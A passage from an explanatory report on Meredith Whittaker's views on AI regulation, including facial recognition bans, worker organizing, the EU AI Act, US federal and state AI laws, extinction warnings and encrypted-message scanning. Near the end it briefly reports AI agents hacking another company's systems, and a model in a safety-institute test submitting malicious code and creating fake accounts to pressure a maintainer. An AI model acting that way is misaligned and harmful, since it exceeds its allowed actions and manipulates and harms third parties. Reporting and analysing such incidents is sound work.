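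For now, though, she is asking for voluntary changes from companies she doesn't trust to regulate themselves. She says Google and Apple are talking to Signal and that she is "cautiously optimistic". A law could make the opt-out compulsory, but competition rules might require Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android that Gemini has, which would let more companies read the screen.

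### Facial recognition and the case for bans

Whittaker's best-known call for a ban came in January 2020, when she told the House oversight committee that companies and governments should stop using facial recognition in "sensitive social and political contexts". She wanted a moratorium until researchers had fully studied the risks and lawmakers had written adequate rules with the communities most affected.

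Part of her case was that the technology failed. Her written testimony described a trial in New York that did not correctly identify a single driver, and eight police trials in London with an average error rate of 96 percent. The London figure is the share of the system's alerts that were wrong, not the share of all faces. Even good software will flag many people wrongly when it searches a crowd for a few. If cameras scan 10,000 people, ten of them wanted by the police, a system that finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one in every thousand others will produce about ten false alerts, so more than half its alerts will be wrong.

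Perfectly accurate software would not have satisfied Whittaker. She told the committee that IBM had used New York police footage, filmed without its subjects' consent, to train software that could search for people by skin tone. Better accuracy would make such a tool more useful for racial profiling. She also described the Florida prosecution of Willie Allen Lynch, whom the police identified through a match that the software rated as very uncertain. The defense did not learn of this at trial, and testing the software would not have prevented that. She called audits a step in the right direction but feared "checkbox certification", in which a vendor passes a narrow test and then advertises its product as fair for every use. The tests also depended on the companies' cooperation. In remarks transcribed by the podcast Congressional Dish (2020), she noted that the government's standards institute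 had examined 189 algorithms but that Amazon had not submitted its own.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that takes money from technology companies, opposed her at the hearing. His position is the title of ITIF's *Congress Should Support, Not Hinder Commercial Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020). He argued that newer algorithms were more accurate than older ones, and he was right about the trend. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) also reports that accuracy has generally risen, and it lists benefits such as security and faster identity checks. But it cites a 2023 study of 158 systems, sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security, in which 99 percent gave higher similarity scores to people with lighter skin. A lower score is not always an error, but it makes one more likely. Castro's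 argument responds to her complaint about errors but not to her complaint about power, since a more accurate system can follow more people.

Congress has passed no general ban, and local bans have a mixed history. San Francisco stopped its city agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, and Boston followed in 2020. Portland, Oregon, went further that year and banned it in private businesses open to the public, such as shops. Then crime rose and some legislators changed their minds. Virginia effectively banned its use by local police in 2021 but allowed it again in 2022 if the software scored at least 98 percent in a government accuracy test. The state had roughly followed Whittaker's call for a halt until there were rules, but then adopted the kind of certification she had warned against. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020 and relaxed the ban two years later for violent crimes.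 Bans also need someone to check that they are followed, as companies' principles do. In 2025 *The Washington Post* revealed that New Orleans police had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network despite the remaining limits.

### Worker power

Whittaker places more hope in organized workers than in legislators. When *The Wire* asked her in 2023 whether there was any hope, she pointed to organizing and "the unions on the frontline". Her experience at Google explains some of this. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract. In November some 20,000 employees walked out after *The New York Times* reported that the company had paid $90 million to an executive who left after being accused of sexual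 misconduct, which he denied. Within months Google stopped forcing employees to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court, but it did not grant their demand for a worker on the board.

Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, another leader of the walkout, accused Google of retaliation, which it denied, and both had left by the end of July 2019. Google fired several other activists that autumn, and about 50 employees in 2024 after protests against a cloud contract with Israel. Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir, a data analysis company that won a contract worth up to $480 million for its software in 2024. Google's staff changed their employer's conduct for a few years but had little effect on the Pentagon's. This also weakens a common objection to the protest, that unelected engineers should not overrule a democratic government on defense, because the engineers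 refused to do the work themselves and the government found other contractors.

The Hollywood writers won something more durable in 2023, because they had a union and a contract. After a 148-day strike, the studios agreed that AI could not count as a writer and that its output could not reduce a writer's pay or credit. Studios could not require writers to use AI, and they had to tell writers when material they gave them was AI-generated. Writers could use AI if the studio agreed. The union could enforce these terms through arbitration, so they met the test that Whittaker had applied to ethics principles. The contract left open whether studios could train AI on the writers' scripts, though the union reserved the right to argue that they could not.

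Few of the workers Whittaker worries about have comparable leverage. The people who label data and filter violent text for AI companies are scattered across many countries, and a company can replace them quickly. Google probably listened to its engineers in 2018 because they were hard to replace, and AI that writes software may erode that advantage. Unions also do not automatically represent everyone a technology affects. The writers negotiated for themselves, and a police union might well push for facial recognition.

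Workers may also use their influence for aims that Whittaker does not share. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They worried that AI used to build better AI could advance too fast for people to control. Whittaker had described a similar kind of warning as a distraction in 2023, and pacing development would not by itself break up a company or stop it from collecting data. The signers did share her view that their employers should not make such decisions alone. But their goal was harder to achieve than that of the Maven protesters, who only needed a single company to give up a contract.

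## Her comments on the EU AI Act and US policy

When Whittaker discusses an AI law, she asks whether it changes how large technology companies make money, and she rarely goes through it clause by clause. Her usual complaint about lawmakers in Brussels and Washington is that they avoid this question. Her most detailed comments date from 2023 and early 2024, when the European Union was finishing its AI Act and Congress was holding its first hearings on ChatGPT.

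### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and was the first law to cover AI as a whole. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, trace its design to European product safety law, which requires products to meet certain standards before companies can sell them. The Act's requirements depend on how AI is used. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behavior or reading employees' emotions. For a longer list of high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and border control, developers have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Most other uses carry few new duties or none. Legislators later added separate rules for general-purpose AI, the EU's term for models with many uses, such as those behind chatbots. Developers have to document these models and publish a summary of the training data. For the most powerful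 models, they also have to test for serious risks and report serious incidents.

Whittaker told Fritz in an interview published in early 2024 that Europe wanted to stop American companies from entrenching their power, but did not want any rule that might keep a European company from becoming a "mythical national champion". She doubted that such a champion would emerge, because the American companies had grown large through surveillance.

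The negotiations support her view of Europe's motives. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed regulating developers of general-purpose models only through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France was protecting Mistral, its leading AI startup. A few months later, Mistral took money from Microsoft and began selling its models through Microsoft's cloud. But the final Act contains binding duties for these developers.

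In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, from spring 2024, she complained that regulation was "full of loopholes" for the military and the police, and that regulators would not address the surveillance business model. The Act does exempt military AI, and it lets police use live facial recognition in public for some purposes. Part of the reason is that EU treaties leave national security to the member states. She is also right that the Act does not restrict targeted advertising as such. However, other EU laws restrict it to some extent, and one bars online platforms from targeting ads at children.

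Whittaker supported one detailed proposal for the Act. *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, April 2023) argued against exempting the developers of general-purpose models. She signed it as chief adviser to the AI Now Institute but was not among those who led the work. The institute counted more than 50 signatories.

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act attached its main duties to high-risk uses. Because a general-purpose model has no fixed use, its developer would have had almost no duties, and a small company that adapted the model to screen job applicants would have been responsible for all the compliance work. Gebru and colleagues objected that the small company usually cannot see the training data or fix the model's faults. They also opposed a version from the member states that let a developer avoid responsibility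 by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions. They warned that narrow tests could become a "superficial checkbox exercise". Whittaker had made a similar criticism of facial recognition audits in 2020.

The final Act put duties on developers, so the signatories won their main point. But the details depend on a code of practice and on technical standards that private bodies write. Kaminski and Selbst call the result a "legal exoskeleton", hard law around a soft interior. They add that the Act gives individuals no right of redress, although its stated purpose is largely to protect their rights.

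The argument for sorting AI by risk is that one rule can't suit every use. A spam filter and a program that rejects job applicants may work in similar ways, but only the second can deprive someone of a living. Lazaro Cabrera (2025), in *Europe’s Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk*, defends the Act's reporting duties because incident reports can reveal harms that earlier checks missed. Public authorities also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights, which is close to what Whittaker asked Congress for in 2019. But the Act has a serious gap, according to Lazaro Cabrera, because a developer can decide that its system is not really high-risk, and a regulator will see the reasoning only if it asks.

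The Act began to lose political support almost at once. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, criticized it in a September 2024 report on European competitiveness. In February 2025 the Commission dropped a companion law on liability for damage caused by AI. That November it proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI, which were due to start in August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to delay them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay affects the part of the Act that covers the everyday harms Whittaker cares about most. She does not appear to have commented publicly on the delay.

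### Congress, the White House and the states

In September 2023 the US Senate prepared the first of nine closed "AI Insight Forums". The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the heads of Google, Nvidia and Palantir. *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I.* (Lazzaro, 2023) quotes Whittaker's comment that this was a gathering for staffers who "want pictures with tech industry AI celebrities". She was a little unfair, because the president of the Writers Guild of America also attended, and Whittaker said the next month that the guild had done the best job of regulating AI so far. But the outcome suited her argument, since the senators' May 2024 roadmap recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense and left regulation to the committees.

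The Senate's public hearings also relied heavily on industry. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed six hearings that a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 and found that senators often repeated companies' claims without the caveats. For example, Altman said that current systems could not yet help cure cancer, but at a later hearing the chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Ten of the witnesses represented industry, but Leach gives the total as 16 in one place and 21 in another, so their share was either 63 or 48 percent. The transcripts also cannot show that witnesses changed anyone's mind, since the senators may already have believed in AI's benefits.

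Asked at a *Washington Post* event on October 26, 2023, whether she was optimistic about Congress, Whittaker called the prospects "pretty barren ground" because Congress had failed for more than 20 years to pass a federal privacy law, according to *Transcript: The Futurist Summit* (2023). She also said technology companies were spending billions of dollars on lobbying. The figure she gave Fritz, hundreds of millions, is easier to defend, because the largest technology companies each report spending tens of millions a year or less on federal lobbying.

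The Spokesman-Review's *Tech execs fear future with AI* reported the "barren ground" remark alongside news of President Biden's coming executive order on AI, although she was talking about Congress. Biden signed the order four days later. Meyer (2023) explains in *AI is lighting a fire under the data privacy debate* that the order made companies share safety test results with the government and notify it when they trained risky models. The order also required a review of how federal agencies buy personal data from brokers, the part closest to Whittaker's concerns. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Whittaker does not appear to have commented on the signed order, or on the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in July 2023.

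The same is true of the long fight over whether Congress should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) considers the vote a clear rejection of federal control, but by November House Republicans were considering another attempt (Alvarez, 2025). A month later Trump signed an order seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft national framework that the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) describes as the latest attempt to override the states.

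Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws say 50 sets of rules would burden small companies most. In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer cites Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who asked Congress to override a law his own state had passed. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) counters that both parties have reasons to let states protect consumers. Transparency International U.S. (2025) adds that many states protect employees who report violations of the law, so if Congress removes the state AI laws, those employees lose much of what they could safely report. This concern bears directly on Whittaker's 2019 testimony.

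Three states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. They give Whittaker only part of what she requested in 2019:

| Her request in 2019 | Closest duty in the three laws |
|---|---|
| Assess a system's effects before anyone buys or uses it | Publish a safety framework, mainly for catastrophic risks |
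| Waive trade secrecy so that outsiders can examine products | Annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Tell the public which systems are used in decisions about consumers | None |
| Protect whistleblowers and employees who refuse work on grounds of conscience | Whistleblower protection in California, but no right to refuse work |

These laws pass the test she applied to ethics principles, because a public authority can enforce them. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. That is a small sum for the largest developers, since Anthropic took in $1 million about every eleven minutes in the second quarter of 2026.

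The main difference between the new state laws and her requests is that the laws regulate the companies that build the most powerful models, while she wanted rules for the police departments, landlords and employers that use AI systems. Other state laws come closer to what she wanted, including rules on AI in hiring and housing and limits on biometric surveillance, but a federal override could remove those too.

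Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress in early December, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Whittaker does not appear to have taken a position on them. Blocking a model is a far stronger power than anything she proposed in 2019, but the proposals, as Transformer describes them, would not limit the collection of personal data or separate cloud businesses from AI developers.

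### Do extinction warnings help companies shape the rules?

In May 2023, more than 350 AI executives and researchers signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Whittaker told Context, a news site, that such predictions overshadowed harms researchers had already documented, such as racial bias in facial recognition.

Whittaker told Fritz that warnings of a superintelligent system work as advertising, because every army would want one and only a handful of companies could build it. She argued that the warnings also shift the regulator's task from workers' rights, surveillance and monopoly to what she called a "fantasy" in her interview with The Wire. In her account, companies meanwhile defend their existing products by claiming that regulation stifles innovation. She concluded that companies use this tactic to co-opt regulation once they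 see it is inevitable. This is usually called regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by the industry they are meant to restrain. Her claim was about the effect of the warnings, and she did not accuse everyone who fears extinction of bad faith.

Some companies have behaved as she described. OpenAI lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk, and the next year Altman signed the extinction statement. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was too imprecise and promised to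 rewrite it.

Research on industry influence suggests that companies more often use a simpler argument. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 articles published around the final AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that fitted its patterns of capture. The most common involved claims that rules are excessive or stifle innovation, and contentious interpretations of existing law. Because the counts come from press coverage, they can't show how often the influence changed a rule. Three of the seven researchers were allies of Whittaker who had signed the 2023 brief with her.

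Companies have also fought laws based on the dangers they warn about. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. The governor vetoed it. The companies' opposition is hard to explain if extinction warnings were mainly a way to get convenient laws. Whittaker could answer that companies like the warnings only until they lead to legal obligations.

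Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Montreal who had signed the extinction statement, supported the bill. In October 2026 he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which is hard to read as advertising for those companies. People like Bengio argue that developers may lose control of systems they do not fully understand, and that competition gives each company a reason to cut corners. They can take both this risk and present harms seriously. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organized the extinction statement, had signed the brief on the AI Act with Whittaker a month before the statement.

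Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed news headlines to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential threats made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. This is good evidence that such headlines don't distract the public, but weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time and hear from lobbyists.

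Whittaker's view of the timing has held up less well than her suspicion of motives. In 2023 she described the warnings as alarmism about a time 20, 40 or 70 years away, and at the *Washington Post* event she called generative AI "not actually that useful". Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower who appeared with her, thought it dangerous to dismiss the technology as hype because the systems were getting better at reasoning, and she was right. Barrett (2026) recalls in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* that in July 2026 swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked into another company's systems. The same month, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

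These incidents show that loss of control is already a practical problem for regulators, though not that AI will cause extinction. They are also consistent with Whittaker's point to The Innovator that technology never acts outside human decisions and accountability. People at the institute ran the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. A law can hold those people and the developer responsible even if nobody intended the attack. One of the three federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for such unintended actions against third parties.

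Barrett shares Whittaker's suspicion of the executives but wants Congress to pass binding law now, partly to prepare for an emergency shutdown. He calls their talk of catastrophe a "misdirection play" and says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could simply slow his own company down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related objection to Amodei's September essay, which called for slower development when Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Both think the executives' motives are a reason to keep them from writing the rules, but don't think those motives justify leaving the most capable models unregulated.

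Amodei's follow-up essay in November set out principles for legislation, including outside audits and evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Such access would open the companies further than Whittaker's 2019 proposal on trade secrecy. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Whittaker uses the same charge, but the administration Sacks advises wants as few rules as possible, while she wants rules that would cost the leading companies much more than Amodei's would. Sacks and Whittaker both have reason to worry that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, although New York limits that problem by exempting developers with lower revenue.

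### Laws to scan private messages

Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, has another objection to AI safety measures. Constantin (2026) reports in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'* that he opposes AI companies' surveillance of their users and runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read. The objection is his, not Whittaker's, but it points to a real conflict between safety and privacy, because a company that looks for people planning an attack has to examine what its users type. Whittaker has faced the same conflict over laws regulating private messages, which she opposes outright.

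Britain's Online Safety Bill proposed to let a regulator order messaging services to look for child abuse material, even in encrypted messages. Software on the phone could do this by comparing each picture with a list of known images before the app encrypts it. Supporters point out that encryption also hides abusers, and that scans of unencrypted services already produce millions of reports a year. Whittaker told an audience in July 2023 that Signal would refuse such an order and leave the country if it had to. *Signal president says company will not comply* (Robison, 2023) quotes her as saying that a back door for "only the good guys" was "mathematically impossible".

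Scanning a picture before encryption leaves the encryption intact, so the mathematics is not quite the issue. Apple designed such a system in 2021 and abandoned it the next year. Her stronger argument is that whoever writes the scanning list decides what every phone searches for, and a later government could add political material. She also mentioned a Nebraska case in which police used a warrant to get Facebook messages between a mother and her teenage daughter about abortion pills, then used the messages in the prosecution. Parliament passed the bill that September and kept the scanning power. Ministers said the regulator would use it only when technically feasible, and Signal stayed in the UK.

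The European Commission proposed similar orders in 2022. Whittaker said in October 2025 that Signal would leave the EU market rather than comply, and the next month member states' governments agreed on a version that kept scanning voluntary. Her opposition is consistent with her support for other regulation because she judges a law by whether it reduces surveillance and concentrated power. Compulsory scanning would give governments, and the companies that run the software, a new way to search everyone's messages. For the same reason, she was on Meta's side in Britain, where WhatsApp also threatened to leave.

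Signal has a direct interest here, because it could not obey a scanning order without giving up the privacy it exists to provide. However, hundreds of cryptographers and security researchers with no connection to Signal have signed open letters against the EU proposal for much the same reasons.
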